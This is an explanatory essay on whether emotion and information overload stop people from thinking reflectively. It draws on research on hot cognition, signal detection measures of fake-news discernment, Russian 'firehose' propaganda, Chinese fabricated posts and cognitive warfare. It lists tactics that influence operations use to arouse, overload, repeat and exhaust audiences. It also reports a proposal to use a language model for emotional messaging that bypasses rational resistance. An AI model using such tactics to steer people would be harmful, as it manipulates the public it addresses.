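# "Hot" cognition and influence operations: do emotion and information overload stop people from thinking reflectively?

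## What are "hot" cognition, reflective thinking and influence operations?

Hot cognition is thinking shaped by feeling or motive, and thinking without that influence is called cold cognition. An influence operation is an organised effort, often covert, to change what a target audience believes, feels or does for the organiser's advantage. Military theorists, governments and many psychologists say that the people running these operations stir emotion and release more information than anyone can evaluate, so that people react to what they see without stopping to check it.

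In a recent example from October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, Russian operatives were spreading fabricated claims about Democratic candidates, AI-altered videos of celebrities and posts that imitated real news outlets, NPR reported in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, told reporters that the Russians wanted to create "a sense of chaos and anarchy". Meduza, in *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for Democrats* (2026), described fake celebrities urging people to reject the party's candidates.

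Suppose a voter scrolling through a phone sees a video in which a famous actor appears to accuse a local candidate of covering up a crime. The voter is furious, sees four more posts on the same subject, and shares the video. According to the standard account, the voter shared it because anger and the number of posts kept them from asking whether the video was real.

Military writers describe this in broad terms. Cognitive warfare is a contested term for operations aimed at how people think and decide. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre (2025) describes it as deliberately targeting cognition to influence what people think, feel and do. A Small Wars Journal article adds that an adversary can overwhelm people's attention and leave them less able to process information. However, *Integrated Emotional Manipulation*, an article in a US Air Force journal, argues that strategists tend to overestimate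 how far operations can manipulate an audience's emotions. Lühring, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Emotions in misinformation studies*, observe that the view that emotion undermines sound judgement dominates misinformation research, although little evidence supports it so far.

### Two meanings of "hot"

The phrase "hot cognition" goes back to the Yale psychologist Robert Abelson, who in 1963 published a chapter called "Computer Simulation of 'Hot' Cognition". Psychologists were then turning towards cognition, and Abelson's models reintroduced affect (broadly, feelings and evaluations), as Stephen Read and Ira Roseman recall in the Association for Psychological Science's *In Memoriam*.

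Abelson's idea is easiest to see in a program he and John Carroll described in 1965, which Wardrip-Fruin (2008) explains in detail in *EP 4.3*. The program simulated the beliefs of a Cold War conservative, modelled on Senator Barry Goldwater. It stored each belief as an actor paired with an action, and gave each actor and action a number for how good or bad the believer considered it. A user then entered a claim and its source, for instance that the Democrat Adlai Stevenson says Cuba threatens Latin America.

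The program used these numbers to decide how to handle each claim. If a favoured source reported a good actor doing something good, or a bad actor doing something bad, the program stored the claim. If a favoured source reported a good actor doing something bad, the program tried denial by constructing the opposite claim and searching its memory for support. If a favoured source reported a bad actor doing something good, the program tried rationalisation by looking for somebody else who controlled the actor, a different aim that could have produced the deed by accident, or a later consequence that would make the deed look bad, as expected. Claims from disliked sources also went through denial or rationalisation.

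This machine could search through several levels of memory before it answered, without agitation or hurry. It was "hot" only in that stored evaluations steered the search. Psychologists now call the human version motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered towards a conclusion the person wants.

In *The Automaticity of Affect for Political Leaders, Groups, and Issues*, the political scientists Lodge and Taber (2005) built on this idea. In their theory, every political leader, group or issue that a person has evaluated carries a positive or negative charge in memory, which comes to mind along with the concept. Their example is a headline containing the letters B-U-S-H. By the time a reader realises that the word refers to the president and not to a plant, their feeling about George W. Bush is already there. The theory, which Lodge and Taber tested with reaction times, applies even to a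 calm reader.

In looser use, "hot" means thinking under strong emotion, such as rage or panic. The Association for Psychological Science's *From "Hot" and "Cold" Cognition to New Directions in Cognitive Science* describes hot cognition as emotion-laden and cold cognition as neutral or logical, which could fit either meaning.

If thinking counts as "hot" whenever it involves emotionally charged concepts, then almost all political thinking is hot, including the thinking people do when they read an accurate newspaper report. An influence operation doesn't create the feelings already attached to these concepts and can at most choose which ones to trigger. It might, however, add strong emotion. Evidence that people have automatic feelings about politicians therefore doesn't show that an angry video stops them from thinking.

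"Hot" cognition can also be slow and deep. Erisen, Lodge and Taber (2014), in *Affective Contagion in Effortful Political Thinking*, argue that early feelings influence the considerations people bring to mind when they deliberate. On that view, a person can reflect at length and stay biased throughout. Lilleker, in *Emotional Motivations and Deep Cognition*, argues that particular emotional states can even lead voters to consider a question more deeply than they habitually would.

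### Fast and slow thinking

Reflective thinking is slow, effortful checking of a claim or a first impression before accepting it or acting on it. Intuitive thinking, by contrast, is quick, takes little effort and relies on heuristics, which are mental shortcuts that replace a hard judgement with an easy cue. For example, people often judge whether a claim is true by whether they have heard it before, which is a much easier question to answer.

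The usual illustration of reflective thinking is a puzzle from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The first answer that comes to mind is ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is five cents. The arithmetic is easy, so the puzzle tests whether a person questions an answer that already feels right.

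Many psychologists think something similar happens with false news, where the headline feels plausible and the reader thinks no further. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) summarize earlier work and report that people in many countries who score higher on Frederick's test tell real news from fake news more accurately. This fits the idea that reflection helps, but it is a correlation between people and doesn't show whether emotion or overload makes a given person reflect less.

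Some psychologists doubt that thinking divides neatly into two kinds. The division is still good enough to state the claim, as long as intuition is not treated as a malfunction. Most of the information people encounter is true, as Hubeny and colleagues point out, so a general readiness to accept it usually serves them well. That readiness becomes a problem when someone fills their feed with false information.

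### What influence operators work with

US government agencies have lately used both "influence operation" and "foreign malign influence", according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"*, and researchers have coined many competing terms. Under the working definition above, somebody must organise the effort, and it must be meant to benefit the organiser. So a neighbour who passes on a false rumour in good faith is not running an influence operation, even if an operator started the rumour.

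In *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems*, Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025) define misinformation as erroneous information, whatever the intent behind it, and disinformation as erroneous information that somebody spreads intentionally. The same fake video can be disinformation when an influence operator posts it and only misinformation when a voter who believes it forwards it.

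Their remaining term, malinformation, means true information used to do harm. For example, an operator might post a genuine photograph of a long queue at one polling station a thousand times on election morning so that people across the state give up on voting. A reader could check the photograph, correctly conclude that it is real, and still be misled about how hard it is to vote. Allred and colleagues consider malinformation understudied. This gap matters because tests of whether people can spot falsehoods will miss this kind of manipulation.

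"Fake news" is a narrower term than any of these. Researchers generally reserve it for fabricated stories that imitate news reports. As Gawronski, Ng and Luke point out in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, most misinformation does not come from anyone posing as a news outlet. Experiments on fake headlines may therefore be a poor guide to how people respond to an angry anecdote in a family chat.

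### Feeling, believing, sharing, doing

In this research, "emotion" can refer to several different things. An affective state is the mood or emotion a person has before encountering a message. An emotional response is what the message makes the person feel. Emotional language is wording that expresses emotion, as distinct from the factual claim it carries and from what the reader feels.

Lühring and colleagues criticise earlier misinformation studies for failing to separate affective state from emotional response, and their own survey of 422 people in Austria is a good example of how to separate them. Participants first rated how strongly they had felt each of 26 emotions over the past few days. They then read 24 true and false news items about Covid-19 and, after each one, reported any anger, anxiety, sadness or joy it had caused. Even for mood, the period a question covers can matter. An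 earlier American study by Cameron Martel and colleagues, on which the Austrian survey was modelled, asked people how they felt "at this moment".

Researchers also sort emotions by valence, from negative to positive, and by arousal, which is how activated a person is in body and mind. Anger and fear are negative and high in arousal, while sadness is negative and low in arousal. Researchers can measure valence and arousal with questionnaires or through physical responses. In *Hot Politics?*, Bakker, Schumacher and Rooduijn showed 397 people video clips in a laboratory, measuring arousal through the electrical conductance of the skin and valence through the activity of facial muscles. Studies of social media often have only the text of the posts, which may not show what readers feel. Readers may be amused by a post full of furious words and badly frightened by a flat statement that the local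 hospital has closed.

The possible outcomes also need to be distinguished. The voter with the phone might be angry at the video and yet think it fake. *Belief* is accepting the claim as true. *Sharing* is passing it on, which people also do to mock, warn or please their friends. An *attitude* is, in Lodge and Taber's terms, a link in memory between an object and an evaluation, so the voter could come to dislike the candidate without believing in the alleged crime. *Behaviour* is what people do away from the message, such as voting, staying at home or refusing a vaccine.

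These outcomes do not always occur together. Allred and colleagues cite findings that older adults share more false information on social media than younger adults, despite being better at recognising it. Exposure to misinformation is also a poor predictor of behaviour. In an American survey that Hubeny and colleagues cite, 73% of participants said they had come across misinformation about Covid-19 vaccines, and those who had were less likely to be vaccinated. But by May 2023 fewer than 20% of Americans were unvaccinated, so most people who came across the misinformation evidently got vaccinated anyway. Most experiments measure judgements of truth, and a smaller number measure sharing. Few measure behaviour, which is presumably the outcome that matters most to an election official or a general.

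### How researchers measure judgements of truth

In a typical experiment, people see a mix of true and false headlines and rate how accurate each one is. Discernment is how well a person tells the two apart, and its simplest measure is the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. In the Austrian survey, participants rated true items 67% accurate on average and false items 23%, a gap of 44 points.

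A single score of this kind can hide large differences between people. *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition (2026)* gives the extreme case, in which two people get the same number of answers right although one believes everything and the other believes nothing. Psychologists separate skill from credulity using signal detection theory, a framework with roots in the analysis of radar, where an operator has to decide whether a blip is an aircraft or noise. Calling a true headline true is a *hit*, and calling it false is a *miss*. Calling a false headline true is a *false alarm*, and calling it false is a *correct rejection*.

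Two quantities come out of the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Gawronski and colleagues give them as:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −0.5 × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, higher rates become positive and lower rates become negative. Sensitivity is written d′ ("d-prime"). The larger it is, the better a person separates true headlines from false ones, and a value of 0 means they are guessing. The threshold, c, is how true a headline has to seem before the person will call it true. A negative c means the person tends to answer "true", and a positive c means they tend to answer "false". Researchers call this tendency response bias.

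A trusting reader might believe 80% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, while a wary reader might believe 60% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones.

| | True headlines called true | False headlines called true | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting reader | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Wary reader | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | +0.29 |

For the trusting reader, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d′, the difference between them, is about 1.10, and c, minus half their sum, is about −0.29. The wary reader's values are 0.253 and −0.842, which give the same d′ but a c of about +0.29. Given equal numbers of true and false headlines, both readers get 70% right. They are equally skilled, but the trusting reader is more credulous. Counting only the false headlines each reader believed would make the trusting reader look twice as bad at telling true from false, because it would leave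 out the true headlines, of which the wary reader rejects twice as many.

Simple subtraction gives both readers the same 40-point gap, but it does not always match d′. Someone who accepts 95% of true headlines and 55% of false ones also has a 40-point gap, with a d′ of about 1.52. Results can therefore shift a little with the choice of measure, especially when people accept or reject nearly everything.

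A person's threshold can also depend on politics. Suppose someone behaves like the trusting reader towards headlines that flatter their own party and like the wary reader towards headlines that embarrass it. Their sensitivity is 1.10 for both kinds of headline, but their threshold differs by 0.59. Gawronski and colleagues call this difference partisan bias. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) treats a wider version, "myside bias", as a separate reason for accepting falsehoods, alongside low sensitivity and a low overall threshold.

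"Emotion makes people fall for false news" could mean several things. If emotion stops reflection, as the standard account holds, d′ should fall, meaning that people get worse at telling true headlines from false ones, whichever side the headlines favour. Anger might instead make people readier to believe everything, which would lower c and leave d′ unchanged, or readier to believe only what suits their party. In all three cases people would believe more false headlines, but the remedies differ. A general warning that makes people suspicious of all news would help if their threshold were too low, but it would not improve their sensitivity.

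In many of the experiments, researchers showed false headlines with a dubious outlet's name attached and true headlines with a mainstream one. This is realistic, but it lets participants score well just by recognising the outlet. Gawronski and colleagues removed the sources in four experiments with 2,423 participants in total, and people could still tell true statements from false ones to a considerable extent. But when the same formulas were applied to sharing, with "would share" in place of "true", whether a statement was true made hardly any difference to whether people would share it.

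## Which tactics are meant to keep people from reflecting?

People who run influence operations rarely publish their plans. Most accounts of their tactics come from researchers and officials who infer the operators' aims from their posts. Occasionally a leak reveals the operators' instructions, which are much better evidence of their aims, but neither kind of evidence shows that a tactic works.

### Propaganda, chaos and leaks

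In *On Cyber-Enabled Information Warfare and Information Operations*, Lin and Kerr (2017) describe influence operations as a way to confront the United States without having to match its armed forces. In a 2017 National Academies briefing, *On Cyber-Enabled IWIO (Information Warfare and Influence Operations)*, Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford, divided the operations into three types.

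A *propaganda operation* continually repeats simple, emotional messages, often false or partly false, to a large audience. Lin took this description from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. A *chaos-producing operation* spreads disorienting material with no apparent purpose, such as reports of disasters that never happened. The messages don't have to agree with each other, so operators can produce many of them quickly. A confused government and public are unlikely to act decisively, which leaves the operator freer to act. A *leak operation* publishes embarrassing secrets, and the breach of secrecy itself attracts attention.

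Lin attributes the power of influence operations mainly to people's failure to reflect. According to the briefing, operators try to stir strong emotions such as fear and pride, which "immunizes targets to real information and rational consideration". However, a leak of genuine documents is malinformation, so it can do damage even when people check it.

Lin (2021), in *Technology and Information Warfare*, gave a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives a fuller explanation. People can use up their limited capacity for processing information, and they mostly rely on fast, intuitive thinking, whatever their education or intelligence. They also tend to reject information that threatens a group they belong to. The volume and speed of information online leave them less time to compare claims. Limited capacity and intuitive thinking would both reduce reflection, but group loyalty would not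 necessarily do so.

Lin's estimates of the danger vary. According to the 2017 briefing, influence operations are decisive mainly when small margins matter, as in a close election, and any effect on an election result is hard to prove. By 2021 Lin was warning that permanent political conflict, encouraged by foreign adversaries, could in the long run threaten American democracy as much as any military attack. The psychology cited in the testimony supports the claim that people use mental shortcuts, but it doesn't show how much an operator can achieve by exploiting them.

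### The firehose of falsehood

By the usual standards of persuasion, which value truth, credibility and consistency, Russian propaganda looks badly designed. Paul and Matthews (2016), in *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model*, tried to explain why it might succeed anyway. The two researchers, from the American policy institute RAND, identified four features:

1. It comes in high volume and through many channels.
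2. It is rapid, continuous and repetitive.
3. It has no commitment to the truth.
4. It has no commitment to consistency.

Much of the volume comes from trolls, whom Russia pays to promote its views and attack its critics in online discussions. Paul and Matthews cite a former troll who said that trolls worked around the clock in twelve-hour shifts, and that each had a daily quota of 135 comments of at least 200 characters. Propagandists can also move fast because they don't wait to check facts, and they sometimes invent events. In one video, a "reporter" appears to be on a battlefield in Donetsk with explosions in the background, but someone turns on a light and reveals that the scene was staged in a room.

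The lack of consistency was clearest after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. Russian sources offered several theories about who was responsible, few of them plausible. In a talk summarised in RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016), Paul compared this to chaff, the material aircraft release to confuse radar. Propagandists put out many explanations to obscure the real one and wait to see which rumours catch on.

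Paul and Matthews expect a high volume of messages to help by using up people's attention, drowning out competing messages, reaching more people and making a claim seem credible because it comes from several sources. High volume can serve two different strategies. An operator who wants people to believe a claim can repeat it until it sounds familiar. A dozen rival explanations, each heard once, gain little from familiarity, but they make more sense if the aim is to make people give up on finding the truth.

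Paul described that aim as "a falling tide sinks all boats," meaning that if most sources deserve distrust, people will discount the trustworthy ones too. In signal detection terms, readers' threshold for believing a claim would rise, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell true claims from false ones, might not change. Such readers could reflect a great deal and still be worse informed than before.

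In their RAND paper, Paul and Matthews did not measure whether the firehose changed anyone's mind. They based their explanations on a brief review of persuasion research, and acknowledged that inconsistency can make messages less persuasive when people examine them carefully. Their argument therefore depends on people not examining the messages carefully, and that assumption needs testing.

### Flooding as distraction

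There is better evidence of intention from China, because in December 2014 an anonymous blogger released emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people in Jiangxi province. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted 43,757 social media posts that workers had sent in to show that they had completed their assignments.

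In China people call such commentators the "50c party" because they are rumoured to earn 50 Chinese cents (about eight US cents) per post. King and colleagues found no evidence of this payment, and government agencies had contributed 99.3% of the posts. The researchers classified a random sample of 200 posts by hand and found none that argued with anyone or taunted a foreign country. Journalists and most academics had believed that the commentators argued with the government's critics. Using a statistical method, the researchers estimated that about 80% of the whole collection was what they called cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans, inspirational quotations and tributes to revolutionary martyrs.

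Zhanggong might have been unusual, so the researchers looked for similar accounts in a random sample of 100 other counties. Cheerleading made up 64% of those accounts' posts, and arguments or taunts about 8%. To check that they had identified commentators correctly, the researchers sent account holders a private message praising a comment and asking whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term. Of those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of the commentators already known from the leak and 19% of a comparison group of ordinary users. The response rate was 6.5%.

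The posts came in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, the district circulated an email about the unrest at 5.30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream". Other bursts coincided with political meetings and holidays, when officials expect protests. The emails included instructions for commentators to "promote unity and stability through positive publicity" and to guide opinion during emergencies. King and colleagues inferred that the government wanted to distract people from anything that could bring crowds onto the streets.

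They estimated that the government fabricated about 448 million posts in 2013, by scaling up from Zhanggong to Jiangxi province and then to the whole country. This total is less certain than it looks because the calculation assumes about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi at one step and 14.68 million at the next. Using the same number both times would give a national total of about 328 million. The paper also estimates that one in 178 posts on commercial sites was fabricated, but this counts all 448 million posts, more than half of which went to government sites. Counting only the 212 million that went to commercial sites gives roughly one in 380.

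An average of one post in 380 is too few to call a flood. If the posts distracted people, they probably did so by arriving together at particular moments or by filling the comment pages of government websites. King and colleagues say they could not measure how distracting the posts were.

This operation also fits the standard account badly because its content was bland and cheerful. King and colleagues cite research in which distraction left people less angry than dwelling on an issue did, and a government that fears protest has good reason to calm people down.

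### Six intended effects

Operators can try to prevent reflection by arousing people, overloading them, repeating a claim, imitating popularity, dividing people by identity or exhausting them.

| Intended effect | How it might reduce reflection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arouse | Fear or anger prompts people to react at once | A 2014 social media hoax about an explosion and a toxic cloud in Louisiana |
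| Overload | People receive more than they can evaluate in the time available | Russia's rival explanations for the downing of MH17 |
| Repeat | A claim's familiarity takes the place of checking it | The debunked claim that Poland's president wanted Ukraine to return former Polish land, which Russian propaganda revived |
| Imitate popularity | Apparent agreement takes the place of judgement | Chinese officials posting as ordinary citizens |
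| Divide by identity | People defend their group without weighing the claim | Russian efforts to worsen divisions in the United States during the 2020 election |
| Exhaust | People stop trying to follow the subject | Russian trolls posting in shifts around the clock |

The evidence of intention differs from row to row. For the Chinese posts, it consists of written instructions. For the 2020 election, it is a finding by the US National Intelligence Council, which Lin quoted to Congress. The Council concluded with high confidence that Russian organisations tried to damage Joe Biden's candidacy, weaken confidence in the election and aggravate social divisions, partly by passing unsubstantiated allegations to American media and officials.

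The evidence of intent is weakest for exhaustion. WGCU (2026), a Florida public broadcaster, says in its introduction to an interview with Matthews that the firehose gets people to tune out by giving them too much information. That may well happen, but the trolls' quotas show only that their employers wanted a lot of comments.

Some of these effects also work against each other. An angry reader may keep reading and sharing all evening, while an exhausted one stops doing both. An operator who needs people to spread a rumour would want to avoid exhausting them, but exhaustion would help an operator who wants people to ignore a protest.

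### Cognitive warfare and its critics

Writers on cognitive warfare use the term to cover all of these effects. François du Cluzel and Bernard Claverie developed the concept in work for NATO, and *Emotionally based strategic communications as a new tool in defensive cognitive warfare* (2026) builds on it. The article describes adversaries who create doubt, "moral fatigue" and emotional divisions to paralyse decisions and weaken societies. It treats stress, fear and overload as separate conditions, each of which can impair self-reflection and make people more reactive.

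The article's proposed defence relies on much the same mechanism. Under human supervision, a large language model would monitor the public mood through social media, help write messages to make it more positive, and adjust them as the mood changed. According to the article, one advantage of emotional narratives is that they can get around "purely rational resistance". If that is true, the defence would also work partly by keeping people from reflecting, though for a purpose its supporters consider good.

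Critics first object that cognitive warfare has no agreed definition. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 orders the Department of War to propose one. Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026) think the concept is useful, but they say in *Cognitive Warfare* that some definitions emphasise the attacker's methods, others the effects on the target, and others whether the target is an individual or a population. Lin made a similar complaint about older military vocabulary, in which "information operations" is often another name for psychological operations.

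Rushing and colleagues try to repair the concept with the OODA loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of how people make decisions. A person observes a situation, orients themselves by interpreting it, decides what to do and acts. A cognitive attack disrupts one or more of these steps. Some effects, such as a delayed decision, appear within minutes or days, while others, such as a loss of trust in institutions, build up over weeks or years.

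This is clearer but very broad. The short-term effects include hesitation and overconfidence, which are close to opposites. The attacker would succeed if a commander acted rashly, after too little reflection, or kept rechecking reports, perhaps reflecting too long. Evidence that an operation "affected cognition" would not show which of these had happened. Nearly every message that works, including an accurate storm warning, affects cognition somehow.

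"Resilience" raises a similar problem. If analysts call a population resilient because propaganda failed to move it, they can't use its resilience to explain the failure. They would need to measure resilience beforehand, for instance by testing how well people tell true claims from false ones, and then see whether it predicts who resists. Rushing and colleagues recommend measurable outcomes, such as how long decisions take and how often they are wrong, but they illustrate their framework with an imaginary case, so they have not yet shown that any real campaign worsened anyone's decisions.

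### From exposure to behaviour

Lin and Kerr consider an operation successful when the target makes choices that favour the operator, according to Stanford's *Greatest cyber threat to democracies in 'brain space'*. That is a demanding test because, if the operation works as the standard account describes, people must see the message, become emotional or overloaded, reflect less as a result, believe or share something they otherwise wouldn't have, and then behave differently.

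Suppose an operator targets a million voters, hoping some will stay home. The percentages below are invented, and each applies only to the people left after the previous step.

| Step | Share who take it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| See the message | 50% | 500,000 |
| Become angry or overloaded | 40% | 200,000 |
| Reflect less because of it | 50% | 100,000 |
| Believe or share the claim because of it | 20% | 20,000 |
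| Stay at home because of it | 10% | 2,000 |

The operator could truthfully report reaching half a million voters, although only 2,000 of the million, or 0.2%, changed what they did. Even if 80% of the people at each step went on to the next, only about 33% would reach the end. Doubling the number of people who see the message doubles the number who change what they do, and so does doubling the share who become angry. Buying more exposure may be easier than angering a larger share of viewers, which could be one reason operators rely on volume.

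Exposure is also the easiest step to measure. The Social Science Research Council points out that researchers can roughly estimate how many people might encounter a piece of content, but find it much harder to learn how it affects them. Even exposure figures need context, which news reports have sometimes left out. They have described tens of thousands of bots spreading disinformation on Twitter without mentioning that the site had roughly 160 million daily active users.

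A message can do harm even if the final number is small. Two thousand voters could decide a close election, and Lin expects influence operations to matter most in close elections. People who share the message also show it to others, who then start at the first step.

The table covers only people who were influenced because they reflected less. Others might believe a claim because it sounds familiar, without any strong feeling, or might read a genuine leaked document carefully and change their vote. An operation could therefore change behaviour even if emotion and overload had no effect on reflection, so evidence that it changed behaviour would not by itself confirm the standard account.

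## How could emotion weaken reflective thinking?

Psychologists have proposed four main ways that emotion could interfere with reflection. A feeling could arise before any deliberate thought and bias the thinking that follows, or people could treat the feeling as evidence. A strong feeling could also crowd out their other aims, or make them less willing or able to examine an argument.

### Feelings that arrive first

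Lodge and Taber explain automatic feelings about politicians by treating long-term memory as a network of linked concepts. Reading a politician's name in a sentence activates the concept of that politician within 100 to 200 milliseconds, and the activation spreads to the linked party, policies and feelings. For a moment these associations come to mind more easily than others, so they can influence how the reader interprets the rest of the sentence.

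To test whether the feeling comes automatically, Lodge and Taber ran three experiments with a total of 337 politics students at Stony Brook University in New York. A political word, such as "Republicans" or "taxes", flashed on a screen for 200 milliseconds. After a short blank, a second word appeared, such as "rainbow" or "cancer". The student pressed a button to say whether it was good or bad, but was not asked to judge the political word. If students who disliked Republicans had a bad feeling as soon as they saw "Republicans", they should then have been quicker to call "cancer" bad and slower to call "rainbow" good.

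The students' reaction times followed this pattern when the second word came 300 milliseconds after the first. Conscious expectations take about 500 milliseconds to form, so the students could not have produced the effect deliberately. When the gap was one second, the effect disappeared, as expected if the automatic activation had faded.

The second words in the first experiment were adjectives such as "horrible", which students might already have associated with particular politicians. The effect was the same in the other two experiments, which used unrelated nouns. However, Lodge and Taber acknowledge that the task of sorting words into good and bad may itself have put students in an evaluating frame of mind.

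These experiments are good evidence that political feelings arise quickly, but the students never had to think about a political claim. In the third experiment, the effect was stronger among students who knew more about politics, although there was no such difference in the second. Lodge and Taber expect knowledgeable people with strong attitudes to be especially biased, and such people have presumably thought about politics more than most. This mechanism could produce partisan bias without making people any worse at telling true claims from false ones.

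### Feelings as evidence

The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people often answer a hard question by consulting their feelings. Someone who has to judge something complicated notices how they feel, assumes the feeling is about that thing, and uses it as the answer.

In 1983, Schwarz and Clore had interviewers telephone people on sunny and rainy days to ask how satisfied they were with their lives. People reached on rainy days said they were less satisfied. But if the interviewer first asked about the weather, the difference disappeared, apparently because people realised that the rain might explain their mood. More generally, Lerner and Keltner (2000) report in *Beyond valence* that feelings have little or no influence on a judgement once people attribute them to a source unrelated to that judgement.

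The weather result, the theory's most famous demonstration, has not held up well. In 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless examined survey answers from more than a million Americans and found almost no relation between the day's weather and life satisfaction. But people might still use stronger feelings as evidence.

A voter who learns that rain caused their bad mood can discount the mood, but anger provoked by an influence operation may be harder to discount. A voter who is furious about a fake video of a candidate already knows that the video caused the anger, and may take the anger as a sign that the candidate did something wrong. Reminding this voter where the anger came from would not help unless they also learned that the video was fake.

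Schwarz later suggested that people also use their moods to judge how carefully they need to think. In this account, they take a bad mood as a sign that something is wrong and needs attention, and a good mood as a sign that their usual habits will do. If so, cheerful propaganda, such as the patriotic slogans that Chinese officials posted, should reduce reflection more than alarming propaganda, such as a hoax about a chemical explosion.

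### Feelings that crowd out other aims

The economist George Loewenstein's theory is closest to the everyday idea that people can be too upset to think. In a 1996 article, Loewenstein grouped strong emotions with hunger, pain, sexual desire and drug cravings as "visceral" influences. As one of these gets stronger, people's attention narrows to the present and to whatever would satisfy or relieve the feeling. People can weigh a mild feeling against their other aims, but when it is very intense they may knowingly act against their own interests.

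Dan Ariely and Loewenstein tested this in 2006 with 35 male students in Berkeley, California, by comparing the answers of sexually aroused men with those of men who were not aroused. The aroused men said they were more willing to do morally questionable things to obtain sex, and less likely to use a condom. The sample was small, and the experiment measured only what the men predicted they would do.

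Irritation at a headline is also much milder than sexual arousal. In Loewenstein's theory, the effect depends heavily on how intense the feeling is, so most political posts should do little to weaken reflection in this way. A false report of a toxic cloud might stop someone who lives next to the chemical plant from thinking reflectively, but people reading about it from another state would probably be calm enough to check it.

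### Arguments and cues

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model and Shelly Chaiken's similar heuristic-systematic model are theories of persuasion from the 1980s. In both, people examine an argument closely when they have the motivation and the ability to do so. When they lack either one, they rely more on cues, such as the speaker's reputation.

Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested the role of motivation in 1981. University students heard a proposal that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Some heard that the exam might begin the following year, which would affect them, and others that it might begin in ten years. The arguments were either strong or weak, and the proposal supposedly came from either a national commission on higher education or a class at a local high school. Students who might have to take the exam were influenced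 mainly by the quality of the arguments, while the others were influenced more by the source.

This experiment did not manipulate emotion. Its result applies to an angry voter only if anger reduces the voter's motivation or ability to think about the arguments, and other emotions might do the opposite. In a 1990 experiment by Herbert Bless and colleagues, students in a good mood found weak arguments about as persuasive as strong ones, while only strong arguments persuaded students in a sad mood, who seem to have paid more attention to the content.

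In Chaiken's model, people keep thinking until they feel as confident as they want to be. An emotion that makes them confident too early, as anger plausibly could, would cut reflection short. One that makes them want more certainty, as anxiety plausibly could, would prolong it. But anxiety might also use up the attention people need for thinking. *All Negative Moods Are Not Equal* describes a widely held view that both anxiety and sadness interfere with processing information, but cites psychologists who question whether these moods necessarily make thinking less systematic.

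An emotion can affect motivation, ability and confidence in different directions, so these models can explain almost any result after the fact. They are testable only if a researcher specifies in advance what a particular emotion will do.

### Why kinds of emotion should differ

*Negative affect and social perception* (Bodenhausen, 1994) found in three experiments that anger and sadness affected people's judgments differently. A theory based only on how pleasant a feeling is would not predict this, because both are unpleasant. In the first experiment, angry people relied on stereotypes more than sad people did when judging others, and sad people were no different from people in a neutral mood. In the other two, people read arguments for unpopular positions, and the credibility of the person making the argument influenced angry readers more than sad ones.

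Lerner and Keltner propose that each emotion comes with particular appraisals, or interpretations of a situation, which people carry over to new situations. Anger involves certainty about what happened, a belief that somebody else is responsible, and a feeling that people can control events. Fear involves uncertainty and a feeling that circumstances determine what happens.

They tested this by measuring how prone 97 students were to fear and anger, then telling them that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asking them to estimate the annual deaths from each of 12 other causes, such as strokes and floods. After accounting for the overlap between the two traits, the researchers found that students more prone to fear gave higher estimates and students more prone to anger gave lower ones. The study measured lasting tendencies and didn't make anyone angry, so it can't establish that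 anger caused the lower estimates. It also measured how risky the world seemed to the students, not how carefully they thought.

In 2001, Larissa Tiedens and Susan Linton connected appraisals to reflection more directly. In their experiments, people feeling emotions associated with certainty relied more on cues than people feeling emotions associated with uncertainty. That would explain why anger led Bodenhausen's participants to rely on the source, since angry people feel sure of what happened.

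An angry person's appraisals don't automatically carry over to every later judgement. Lerner and Keltner describe an experiment in which anger about a crime made people more punitive in unrelated cases, but only if the criminal had escaped punishment. In another experiment, anger had less effect when people expected to account for their judgements.

More careful thinking doesn't always produce better judgements. *Sadness and susceptibility to judgmental bias* (Bodenhausen, Gabriel and Lineberger, 2000) found that sad people were more susceptible than people in a neutral mood to anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just considered. This is probably because seriously considering the number brings to mind facts that fit it, so thinking harder can strengthen the bias.

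Particular emotions are hard to isolate in experiments because a film or memory that makes people angry often also makes them anxious or sad. *The Influence of Emotion on Trust* (2016) uses a statistical analysis to try to separate them. In its experiment, negative emotions reduced trust only if they made people less certain about their situation, which suggests that certainty matters as well as whether a feeling is pleasant.

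### Does anxiety open minds and anger close them?

Political scientists have their own version of this contrast, affective intelligence theory, which George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen set out in a 2000 book. It describes two emotional systems. The disposition system supports habits, such as voting for one's usual party. The surveillance system watches for threats and produces anxiety when it finds one, which interrupts the habit and prompts the person to look for information. In later versions of the theory, anger also supports habit and leads people to defend what they already believe. If the theory is right, frightening propaganda could backfire by prompting voters to check it.

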